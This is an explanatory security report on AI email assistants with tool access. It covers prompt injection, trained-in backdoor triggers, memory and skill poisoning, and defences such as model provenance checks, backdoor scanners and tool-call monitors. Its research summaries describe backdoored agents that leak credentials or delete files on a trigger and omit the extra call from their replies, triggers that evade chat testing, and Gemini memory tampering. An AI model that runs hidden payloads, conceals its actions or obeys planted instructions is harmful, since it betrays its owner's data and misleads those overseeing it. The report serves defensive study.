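# AI assistants with email and tool access: hidden triggers and the permissions that limit the damage

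## How an email assistant works and what a triggered payload is

An AI email assistant is a language model connected to a person's mailbox and other software so that it can act on their behalf. It can search and summarise mail, draft replies and, if its owner allows it, send messages, change a calendar or run programs. In October 2026, Google launched an agent that writes and runs code and works with Gmail, as CBS News reported in *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*. People also install open-source assistants on their own computers. The most visible is OpenClaw, first released in November 2025.

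An email assistant reads text that anyone can send to it and has access to its owner's accounts, so an attacker who can influence the assistant gets some use of those accounts. One way to influence it is through a dormant rule, a hidden disposition of the form "if this appears, do that", which has no visible effect until its condition is met. How much harm follows depends largely on what the surrounding software lets the assistant do.

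### The parts of an assistant

The developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt his definition in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. An email assistant that fits this definition has five parts.

- The model takes in text and produces text. It does nothing else.
- The harness is the software around the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists its duties: it prepares the model's context, manages sessions and memory, exposes tools, runs tool calls, supplies credentials, applies approval rules and feeds results back.
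- Tools are ordinary programs with a fixed set of arguments, for example "search the mailbox" or "send a message".
- Credentials are the keys and tokens that make other services accept the harness's requests. Google divides access to Gmail into scopes. One lets a program see and edit labels, and another lets it "Send email on your behalf." A program with the sending scope can send mail whoever thought up the contents.
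- Memory is what the harness keeps between conversations and loads back in later. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined it is a handful of text files, some for long-term lessons and some for the day's events.

Owners can extend an assistant with add-ons, meaning skills, plugins and tool servers. A skill is mostly written instructions for reaching a goal, sometimes bundled with programs. The model's output at run time determines which tools run, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different runs.

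The example in the rest of this report is one person's assistant. It can search and read the owner's mail, draft and send messages, edit the calendar, read files, fetch web pages and run commands on the owner's computer. Sometimes the owner types a request and reads the answer (foreground operation). The assistant also checks the mailbox on a schedule while nobody is watching (unattended operation). These powers are broad, but OpenClaw and similar assistants offer about the same range.

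### One request through the loop

Suppose the owner types "summarise my new mail".

1. The harness assembles a long text. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, relevant memory, the recent conversation and the owner's request.
2. The model processes this text and emits a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for unread messages. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own."
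3. The harness parses the tool call, applies whatever checks it has, and runs the search with the owner's credential. Say it finds twelve messages.
4. The harness appends the twelve messages to the text and sends the whole of it to the model again. In Anthropic's interface the results of the owner's own tools go back inside a message that carries the user's role.
5. The model emits either another tool call, perhaps to open an attachment, or the finished summary. The loop ends with the summary, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

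Two things about this loop matter for security. Step 3 is the only step where anything happens outside the model, so it is the natural place for software that allows or refuses tool calls. After step 4, the model's input contains the owner's request and twelve pieces of text by other people, and the model produces its next tool call from all of it. Pirch and colleagues found this arrangement in all four agents they studied, none of which deliberately isolated one tool's results from the next tool's call.

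### When nobody is watching

The loop can start without a person. OpenClaw's scheduler runs in the harness process, outside the model, and stores its jobs in a database so that they survive a restart. A new message can also start a run. The setup in OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* puts the sender, subject and body of each incoming email directly into the prompt. Unless the owner configures a separate agent, the run uses the default agent with all of its tools. OpenClaw's developers recommend a restricted reader agent instead.

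OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes an unattended run as one where "no one is present to clarify or approve" (the word "payload" there just means whatever a scheduled job runs). According to the same documentation, a job created by the assistant gets no more tools than the assistant had at that moment, but a job created by the owner without naming any tools gets all of them. So in the example, an owner who sets up a half-hourly mail check in the quickest way has probably let it run commands.

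Willison called the ability to run on a schedule a "killer feature" of OpenClaw and similar software, and noted that Anthropic had added recurring tasks to its Cowork product. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a reporter gave ChatGPT permission to watch an inbox and then stopped checking it. An owner who asks for a summary and sees the assistant sending mail can stop it, but if the assistant runs on a schedule, the owner may not find out until someone reads the log.

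### Why a stranger's email can work as an instruction

Developers try to separate the owner's words from everyone else's by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags (system, user, assistant, tool) and training the model to give each role a different level of authority. The model should use text from a tool as information but never follow instructions in it.

The tags are a weak boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They used identical passages inside different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Yet the classifiers labeled text that merely sounded like a user as user text, even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was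 lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but they measured the confusion before the model began its answer, so it is unlikely to be an after-effect of the answer.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary software security in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got the database to run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with low privileges tricks into using its high privileges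 for them.

The two accounts differ on how deep the problem goes. Ye and colleagues place the fault in how current models represent roles, so a better-trained model might avoid it. David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever exist. Both accounts seem to give someone approving an assistant today reason to assume that text in an email will sometimes work as an instruction.

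This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. At first, most people pictured a user attacking the chatbot they were talking to. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model will later retrieve, and never interacts with the system directly. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. Its list of likely targets already included personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

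### Dormant rules, triggers and payloads

An injected instruction can work immediately. A dormant rule waits. The trigger is the text, topic, date or situation that activates it, and the payload is the action that the attacker wants carried out once the trigger appears. Matsuoka writes the whole arrangement as one conditional policy, which in slightly condensed notation is:

$$
\pi_\theta(a \mid s)=
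\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{attacker}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\
\pi_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0
\end{cases}
\qquad \text{with } s=(x,e,m,h)
$$

Here *a* is the assistant's next output or action, and θ is the model's parameters. The situation *s* is everything the assistant has in front of it: the current conversation *x*, the environment *e* (retrieved emails, web pages, tool descriptions), the stored memory and settings *m*, and the harness state *h*. The trigger predicate *T* is a yes-or-no test on those four inputs. If *T* is 1, the assistant follows the attacker's policy, and otherwise it follows its normal one.

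The attacker wants the payload to run reliably when *T* is 1, and wants the assistant to stay useful, with few accidental activations, when *T* is 0. An assistant with a well-made dormant rule therefore passes every test that doesn't contain the trigger. Testing is bound to miss many triggers because *T* can depend on any of the four inputs. A trigger might be a phrase, a combination of ordinary topics, a date, the presence of a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness.

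The formula doesn't specify where the rule is. The rule can be in θ, which makes it a weight backdoor, or in *m*, *e* or *h* with the model unchanged, which makes it a stored rule.

### Three ways an email can set off the same action

If the example assistant forwards a confidential contract to an outsider just after reading a certain email, there are at least three possible explanations.

The email may have contained the instruction, and the model acted on it immediately. No rule existed beforehand, and none remains once the conversation is gone, unless the assistant saved something to memory.

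A document, message or add-on may also have left a conditional instruction in the assistant's memory or settings weeks earlier. The new email then only has to match the condition, so it can look ordinary. Splitting the attack in two makes each half less suspicious than the whole would be.

Alternatively, the rule may already have been in the model's parameters when the owner installed it. The original developer could have put it there, but so could someone who tampered with the training data or passed on an altered copy. Researchers have built models like this in the laboratory.

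| Case | Where the rule sits | What the email supplies | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection obeyed at once | In the email itself | The instruction | Clearing the conversation and quarantining the email |
| Stored rule | Memory, settings or an add-on | The trigger | Rebuilding memory from records of known origin, restoring settings, removing the add-on |
| Weight backdoor | The model's parameters | The trigger | Replacing the model with a known-good copy |

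All three can leave the same record of tool calls, as Matsuoka points out, so a log that shows the forwarded contract isn't enough to identify the cause. Deleting the email fixes the problem only if it was a plain injection. A trigger sent to an assistant that lacks the rule may do nothing. The person who sets off a rule may not be the one who planted it, since triggers can leak or be discovered.

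Matsuoka judges that most malicious agent actions seen so far needed neither poisoned weights nor stored state, so plain injection is the most likely of the three causes.

### Five conditions for a leak

A rule that activates has not yet leaked anything. Matsuoka's test for a leak is a conjunction of five conditions:

$$
S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the whole expression is false if any term is false. Suppose the payload is to send the owner's tax return to the attacker.

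- *S* is access to a secret. If the assistant cannot open the tax return, and no copy sits in the mailbox, the activated rule has nothing to send.
- *T* is an activated trigger. Without it the assistant follows its normal policy. (For a plain injection, read *T* as "the model acts on the email's text".)
- *A* is authority to act. If the harness refuses the tool call, all that remains is a refused request in the log.
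- *E* is an open outbound channel, an allowed route by which information can leave. If every such route is shut, the assistant may read the tax return and even paste it into a draft, but the draft stays where it is.
- *R* is an adversary who can receive and read the result. A tax return that goes to the owner's accountant by mistake is embarrassing, but the attacker still doesn't have it.

The defender can apply this without using probabilities or knowing what the trigger is. But each letter covers several routes joined by "or". In the example, *E* is true if the assistant can send mail, invite an outside guest to a calendar event, fetch a web page (the request itself carries information to the server), or run a command that uses the network. Blocking outgoing mail leaves the other three, so *E* is still true. Pirch and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can switch to another channel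 when network controls restrict one. Some routes also involve no tool call, such as a remote image that a program loads automatically when it displays the assistant's answer.

The conditions also differ in how reliably an owner can rule them out. The attacker mostly controls *R*, since anyone can set up a mailbox. To rule out *T*, the owner would have to know that no hidden rule exists and that no email will ever work as an instruction, which nobody can currently guarantee. Ordinary software can enforce limits on *S*, *A* and *E*, but it has to run outside the model. Matsuoka notes that a permission list does not guarantee these limits if the model itself interprets it. *S* is hard to make fully false for the example assistant, because its job is to read a mailbox full of secrets.

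### When the payload is deletion or payment

The five conditions are specific to leaks, and other payloads need other things.

| | Leak | Deletion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated trigger | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Authority to act | To read and to send | To delete | To spend, or to instruct someone who can |
| Access to a secret | Needed | Not needed | Usually not needed |
| Channel to the outside | Needed | Not needed | Needed, but an ordinary shop or bank will do |
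| Someone to receive the result | The attacker | Nobody | A payee |
| Failed recovery | Irrelevant, since nobody can recall a leak | Needed for lasting loss | Needed for lasting loss |

In Matsuoka's analysis, the conditions for deletion are an activated rule, authority, a target within reach of that authority, and a failure to contain the damage or recover from it. Closing every outbound channel protects well against leaks but does not prevent deletion. A backup that the assistant's own credentials cannot access does not prevent it either, but it lets the owner recover the files.

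Payment falls somewhere in between. Matsuoka recounts an experiment, BadAgent, in which a cue hidden in a shopping site made a backdoored agent buy a product the attacker had chosen. A rule that blocks unfamiliar web addresses would not have stopped the purchase, because the attack didn't need to send out any secrets and the money went through a channel that a shopping agent needs. The example assistant has no payment tool, but it may still be able to spend the owner's money without anyone having explicitly given it that permission. It can send mail in the owner's name to whoever pays the owner's bills, and it can run commands on a computer where the owner may be logged in to a shop or a bank.

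## Checking the model for triggers trained into it

A weight backdoor is the only kind of dormant rule that an owner installs along with the model. It is hard to inspect because a model file is billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule from them. Researchers have built many backdoored models and can detect some of them, but Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta* that there is no established procedure for certifying a downloaded model as free of backdoors. Someone approving an assistant can still find out who could have altered this particular copy of the model, and can run checks that catch some kinds of rule.

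### How training produces a dormant rule

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs resemble a set of examples. If most of the examples show an assistant doing its job, the rest might show it doing the job plus one extra action. When all the examples in the second group share some feature, such as a date, the model can fit both groups by learning to take the extra action only when that feature is present. This rule is spread across the parameters, like everything else the model has learned, and nobody writes it down anywhere.

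Researchers describe the result with two rates:

$$
\text{attack success rate}=\Pr(\text{payload}\mid\text{trigger present}),\qquad
\text{false-trigger rate}=\Pr(\text{payload}\mid\text{trigger absent})
$$

An attacker wants the first close to 1 and the second close to 0, in a model good enough that people will install it. This is achievable. After some further training on ordinary tasks, one of Syros and colleagues' backdoored models scored 35.6% on a benchmark of terminal work, compared with 31.0% for the clean version. On a second benchmark, it scored two points lower than the clean version. A good benchmark score is therefore no reason to trust a model.

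Once the model is published, its author no longer controls who runs it or in what software. The trigger has to reach the model later, either by chance, as a date or a common word would, or because somebody sends it. Email works well for sending a trigger because the sender chooses when to send it, and a filter that searches incoming mail for commands may miss it, since a trigger need not look like a command.

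### Where the trigger can appear

The trigger can appear in the request a user types. *BadAgent* (2024), by Wang, Xue and colleagues, called this an active attack because it assumed the attacker is the one typing. If the trigger is a common word, the assistant's owner can also set it off unknowingly.

The trigger can be in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool, while the user's request is harmless. Wang and colleagues called this a passive attack. An email containing the trigger falls into this category.

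An agent writes out plans and intermediate thoughts before it acts, and a rule trained into it can operate on these. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Yang, Bi and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (2024), altered what agents did along the way but left the final answer intact. An owner who reads only the answer would see nothing unusual.

### What the experiments found

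The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, who trained models to produce harmful text when a cue such as the stated year appeared. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, the adversarial training even made the behaviour harder to detect.

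Later work on agents had a similar result. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on clean data, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. So a vendor's safety training doesn't show that a hidden rule trained in earlier is gone. The researchers in these studies planted the rules themselves, so the results aren't evidence that any vendor's model contains one.

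*BadAgent* used triggers to make models misuse their tools, whereas earlier attacks changed the text that models wrote. The attack succeeded in more than 85% of triggered trials, but half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned. Li and colleagues copied that proportion to simulate a powerful attacker. Someone who trains and publishes a model could realistically poison that much of its data, but these results are little evidence of whether an outsider could corrupt a large company's training data.

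**Leaks set off by ordinary words.** Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used everyday vocabulary of livestreamers, carers and students as triggers. When the words appeared in a request, the model looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to an outside server. They tested three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The triggers activated this behavior in 94.3% to 98.8% of the requests that contained them. On 5,000 general requests, one-word triggers activated it by mistake 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, and longer combinations did so 0.3% of the time or less.

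The misfire figures probably understate how often a real user would set off the rule, because a carer's vocabulary is much more common in a carer's own requests than in general ones. The attack also needs an agent that stores personal details and can contact arbitrary servers. Zhang and Pei say that hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. Their experiments covered only models that people run themselves.

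**Actions the assistant doesn't mention.** Pallakonda and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to behave normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the models made the tool call the user wanted and, in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests, added another that sent out the user's credentials. At the standard setting, no reply mentioned the extra call. When the researchers showed the unmodified model the same call in its own history, it mentioned the call in over 90% of its replies. The training had therefore taught the models not to mention the call, without explicitly rewarding them for leaving it out. An assistant's account of what it did is weak evidence, so an owner should read the harness's log of tool calls instead. The study covers one model family, one trigger and one payload, so the near-perfect rate may not carry over to other models.

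The closest match to an email assistant is a study by Syros and colleagues, who hid a trigger in material that two coding agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, would come across during a harmless task. The payloads deleted the working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control. In software projects unlike the training examples, the most heavily poisoned models carried out the payload in 84% to 95% of trials. Further training on ordinary coding tasks, which might have been expected to weaken the trigger, raised the best result to 96.2%. Both models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and the researchers poisoned them deliberately. We can't tell from these results how a much larger commercial model would respond to the same treatment.

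**Rules that appear only after compression.** Many people who run a model at home use a quantized copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters that never carried out the payload at full precision. After quantization, the models carried it out in 76% to 100% of triggered cases, under whichever of three formats suited the attack best. In one demonstration, the researchers served the same file from two endpoints that differed only in the precision setting. One behaved like a clean agent, while the attack activated on every probe of the other.

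The effect depends on the conversion method. Liu and Yan tried two more methods on a small scale, and one preserved the attack in 87% of cases while the other stopped it completely. They argue that people deploy models in a different form from the one they audit, but don't claim that any public model is poisoned.

### Could an outsider plant the rule?

All of these attackers controlled the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined a weaker attacker, who can only slip documents into somebody else's training data. As Pallakonda and colleagues summarise it, about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. A bigger training set therefore offers no protection by itself.

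However, the model only learned to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger, which is much simpler than learning to make a correctly formed tool call at the right moment. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered, but their models learned no rule in fine-tuning runs with fewer than 750 of them. Syros and colleagues had no success in unfamiliar settings when poisoned examples made up 10% or less of the data.

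These experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that training a model to make a harmful tool call takes considerably more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish. Someone who controlled a training run is therefore probably a bigger concern for a buyer than a stranger who planted web pages. This assessment could change, because research on poisoning agents through their original training data has only just begun.

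### Planning, memory and tools compared

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, ran seven published attacks in a common framework and grouped them by the part of the agent they altered. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted through later steps in 44% of attacks on planning, 78% of attacks on memory and 60% of attacks on tools. Memory may come out worst because an agent rereads what it has stored. (Rules stored outside the model are the subject of the next section.)

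Unlike the other experiments, this one included several commercial models, among them versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Feng and colleagues left the vendors' weights unchanged and altered the plans, stored documents and tool results around the models. They report BadAgent, which needs poisoned weights, only for open-weight models. The figures therefore show that such alterations can mislead a clean commercial model, but they are not evidence of a backdoor inside one.

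The results also varied widely between models. On web tasks, one memory attack succeeded 95% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and never with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an average across models would be a poor guide to any particular assistant.

### If the model is hosted

With a hosted model, the provider runs it and the customer only sends text and receives text. The customer cannot scan the weights. On the other hand, fewer people have usually handled the model, because there is no adapter or conversion from a stranger unless a vendor has added one. A buyer can ask the vendor:

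- Which model and version does the assistant use, and who runs it?
- Has anyone fine-tuned it since its developer released it, and on whose data?
- Will the vendor give notice before changing any of this?

Customers can easily overlook fine-tuning when an assistant is built on a well-known model. Li and colleagues' backdoored agents included one based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. This isn't evidence of a backdoor in the version OpenAI released. But a small company's customised assistant can contain a hidden trigger that the original model never had, and the customer has no easy way to tell the customised model from the original.

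Matsuoka points out that a provider wanting its customers' mail wouldn't need a backdoor, because it already receives whatever the assistant sends to the model. What the provider keeps and who can read it are separate questions to settle in the contract.

### If the model is downloaded

After a developer trains a model, other people may fine-tune it, merge it with another model, attach an adapter (a small file of changes to the parameters), quantize it or repackage it before a user downloads it. Matsuoka lists all of these people as possible sources of a backdoor, along with a compromised download service. He doesn't treat the developer's country as evidence for or against a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues single out the people who publish quantized copies, because many local users run those copies.

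A reasonable procedure for the builder is:

1. *Identify the exact file.* Record the publisher, the version and a checksum, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Do the same for every adapter. "We use Qwen" is not an adequate answer, because there are thousands of altered copies of popular models.
2. *Trace it back.* List everyone who changed the parameters between the original release and this file. If one of the steps has no identifiable author, choose another copy.
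3. *Compare the checksum with the one the developer published.* A match rules out tampering on the way. It cannot show that the developer's own training was clean.
4. *Scan for ordinary malware before loading anything.* Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates poisoned weights from malicious code hidden in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Conventional security tools are the first defence against the latter.
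5. *Control the conversion.* Use the developer's own quantized version, or make one from the original file. This removes the stranger who would otherwise have done it. It doesn't help against a publisher who prepared the full-precision file in the way Liu and Yan describe, so run the same tests at full precision and in the quantized form, and investigate any difference in the tool calls.
6. *Start again after any replacement.* A new adapter or a different quantization makes it a different model for this purpose.

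For most owners, steps 1 to 3 are probably more useful than any scanner. They are cheap, and they reduce the number of people who could have planted a rule, including one that no scanner would recognise.

### What a scanner can find

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail, checks a model file without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps.

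1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data, and collects 510 outputs.
2. It searches them for pieces of text that keep recurring, which become candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and how far the output departs from the normal answer.
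4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The trigger it recovers doesn't have to be exact, because many backdoors also respond to partial or altered versions of their trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed response to a trigger, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no alarm on the 13 clean models, but a result from so few models is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

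A clean scan can be turned into a rough change in the odds. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$
\text{odds after a clean scan}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}
$$

With *d* = 36/41 and *f* = 0, the multiplier is about 0.12. A buyer who thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of such a backdoor should lower that to about 1 in 800. This is a worthwhile improvement for an automated check, but it applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test, none of which had a payload that called a tool.

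For other kinds of trigger the multiplier may be close to 1, and the buyer would then learn almost nothing from the scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed strings of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated the rule. A scanner that depends on leaked training data would have very little to analyze. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component among several "rather than a silver bullet", and the scanner doesn't work on models available only through a provider's interface.

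Other researchers look for triggers in a model's internal activity. A group at Inria in Paris reports in *LLM Forensics* (2026) that internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The group tested models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with harmless triggers it already knew. A buyer has the harder task of finding a trigger nobody has disclosed. The forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to find undisclosed triggers that are defined by meaning. The attempt worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

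### Checks on behaviour

Other methods look for the rule's effects in what the model does.

| Check | What it needs | Result in tests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at high randomness (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise a bad tool call | Payload appeared in 2–4% of untriggered runs at the highest setting; never in 12,000 runs of a clean model | The researchers already knew the payload |
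| Comparing weights with a clean twin (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The original model and the training recipe | Poisoned models had moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original | Few buyers can train a twin |
| Consistency of request, reasoning and action (Li and colleagues) | The agent's written reasoning and its actions | 2–48% of attacks still got through; 3–24% false alarms | Misses harmful actions that fit the request |
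| Monitoring each tool call before it runs (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Only the tool calls | Caught every payload; 1.73% false alarms | All the payloads were the same one |

The consistency check compares each action with the reasoning just before it. At the end of the task, it also asks the model to reconstruct the user's request from its reasoning and compares the result with the real request. The first comparison should catch a rule that shows up only in the actions, and the second should catch one that also shows up in the reasoning.

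The results vary widely because some payloads were more visible than others. Deleting database rows when asked to update them is an obvious mismatch. Li and colleagues' shopping agent always bought one brand of trainers when asked for trainers, which is consistent with the request. An email assistant that forwards a document when its owner has asked it to forward documents would be similarly hard to catch.

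The tool-call monitor doesn't need access to the model, so it also works with a hosted model if the owner's harness runs the tools. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the suspicious calls were warranted. The classifier alone had a false-alarm rate of 16.35%, which the researchers considered too high to use. Even at the two-stage rate of 1.73%, an assistant that makes 200 tool calls a day would cause three or four false alarms. The test used shell commands, and email may be harder to judge because a message to the wrong recipient looks much like any other.

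### Why a clean chat test is not enough

The easiest check is to talk to the model and look for strange behaviour, but this can miss a hidden trigger because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Standard benchmarks have the same problem, since they average over ordinary behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them, and the larger poisoned model matched the original on average. Scores on four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

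A chat window also lacks the incoming mail and tools that a rule may depend on. Syros and colleagues tied a rule to one tool in one harness. With the tool available, the trigger worked in 63% of trials for the smaller model and 95% for the larger. When they removed the tool but kept the trigger, the success rate fell to zero for both models. It was also zero in a different harness. A tester who tried the correct trigger in a chat window would still have approved these models.

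Switching to another harness doesn't reliably disable a rule either. When Syros and colleagues didn't tie the rule to a tool, models poisoned for one harness still carried out the payload in 74% to 77% of trials in a second harness and 37% to 63% in a third.

A useful test runs the exact model file that will be deployed, at the same precision, in the same harness and with the same tools. The mailbox contains invented messages, and testers judge the model by its logged tool calls. Some runs should have nobody present and some should have the system date moved forward, since both conditions are easy to vary. The test can still miss a trigger that nobody thought to include. Its result also applies only to the setup tested, so adding a tool later means testing again.

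## Checking what the assistant keeps between sessions

An assistant with a clean model can still acquire a stored rule after installation, because its harness saves some of what the assistant reads. Checks on the model file would not find this rule. For example, while summarising the mailbox, the assistant may save a note that includes a conditional instruction from a stranger's email. Weeks later, the owner makes an ordinary request, the harness loads the note because it looks relevant, and the model acts on it.

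By then the owner may have deleted the email. Software that inspects incoming material may miss the attack too, since nothing hostile arrives during the conversation in which the harm happens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, give this as a reason to study such attacks separately from plain injection. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built the consistency check.)

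### Where a stranger's text can stay

The example assistant has four kinds of store that outlast a single request.

- Conversation history is the earlier part of the current session, which the harness sends to the model again with every new request.
- Memory remains after the session ends.
- Settings include the owner's profile, the standing instructions and the schedule. In assistants like OpenClaw, the profile and instructions are text files that the assistant itself can edit, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, describe.
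- Add-ons include skills, and some assistants write new skills from tasks they have finished. (An owner can also install an add-on that was malicious from the start.)

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text gets into the longer-lived stores. The assistant may follow an explicit instruction to save something. It may follow a standing policy, such as saving whatever seems important. The harness may have the model summarize a long conversation, and keep the summary. Or the assistant may turn a completed task into a skill. Only the first needs an explicit instruction to save, so filtering emails for such instructions covers only part of the problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that anything the assistant observes can influence what it stores.

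### An early case, and what Google changed

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a delayed attack on Google's Gemini (*Google Gemini*, on his blog Embrace The Red). Google had already guarded against plain prompt injection: when Gemini read untrusted material, it would not call the tool that opens the user's mail and documents in the same turn. Rehberger's email instead left an instruction in the conversation for later. When the user made the next request, Gemini opened a document that the user had not asked for.

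Rehberger called this delayed tool invocation. Google's block lasted one turn, but the email's text stayed in the conversation. The harm was limited at the time because Google had already closed the image-loading route through which the document could have leaked. Of the five conditions for a leak, *E*, the open outbound channel, was missing, although the trigger worked and the assistant had the access and the authority.

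Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger used the same delay a year later to tamper with Gemini's long-term memory. A document that Gemini was summarising led it to save false facts about the user, which persisted into new sessions. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the attack.

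Google has since added more defences. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists classifiers that remove malicious instructions from emails and files, and a confirmation step for risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. Later that year, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) presented 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, and its threat classes included permanent memory poisoning. It rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical, but lowered the risk to between very low and medium after accounting for Google's new mitigations. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Google blocked delayed tool invocation after that research and confirmed in November 2025 that better classifiers had stopped a later variant.

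Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that by April 2026, Google used a central policy engine to control confirmations and the chaining of tools. Someone choosing an assistant can ask its vendor how long restrictions last after the assistant reads a stranger's text, since they should last beyond the next message.

### The Sleeper Attack benchmark

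Rehberger tested one product, while Li and colleagues compared seven models and three kinds of stored state in a benchmark called Sleeper Attack. The agent reads the attacker's text while handling one request, and the attack counts as a success only if the harmful action happens during a later, harmless request. The benchmark has 474 base cases, covering harms from unauthorised payments to leaked records. Each comes in four versions, making 1,896 cases in total. In the direct version, the attacker wants the action immediately, and the other three versions use conversation history, memory and skills. Li and colleagues judged each attack by fixed rules that checked the order of the tool calls and critical values such as the recipient's address.

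The table gives the mean attack success rate across the seven models, in percent.

| What the attacker plants | Direct | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| An instruction with details missing, which the agent must first get from the user | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| A false fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

On average, models that mostly ignored an instruction when they first read it were three to four times as likely to carry it out when it was later loaded from a store, but rates varied widely by model and type of store. GPT-5.4 never carried out an instruction planted in conversation history but did so in 35.2% of the memory cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of instructions injected directly and 92.6% of those planted in skills, while Llama 3.3 70B never followed one planted in a skill. A model's resistance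 to direct injection therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will follow instructions planted in its own notes.

The user usually had little reason to be suspicious, because six of the seven models still completed everything the user asked for in more than 60% of the attacked runs.

These figures may not predict how often the attack would succeed in practice. The researchers used a different template for the planted text in each kind of store, so the comparison between stores partly reflects differences in wording. Another model simulated the tools, so no real service could refuse a request. When details were missing, a simulated user cooperated readily. However, Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web operations. Two models carried out the attacker's action in 40.0% and 39.3% of 150 tasks each, so the effect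 doesn't depend on the simulation.

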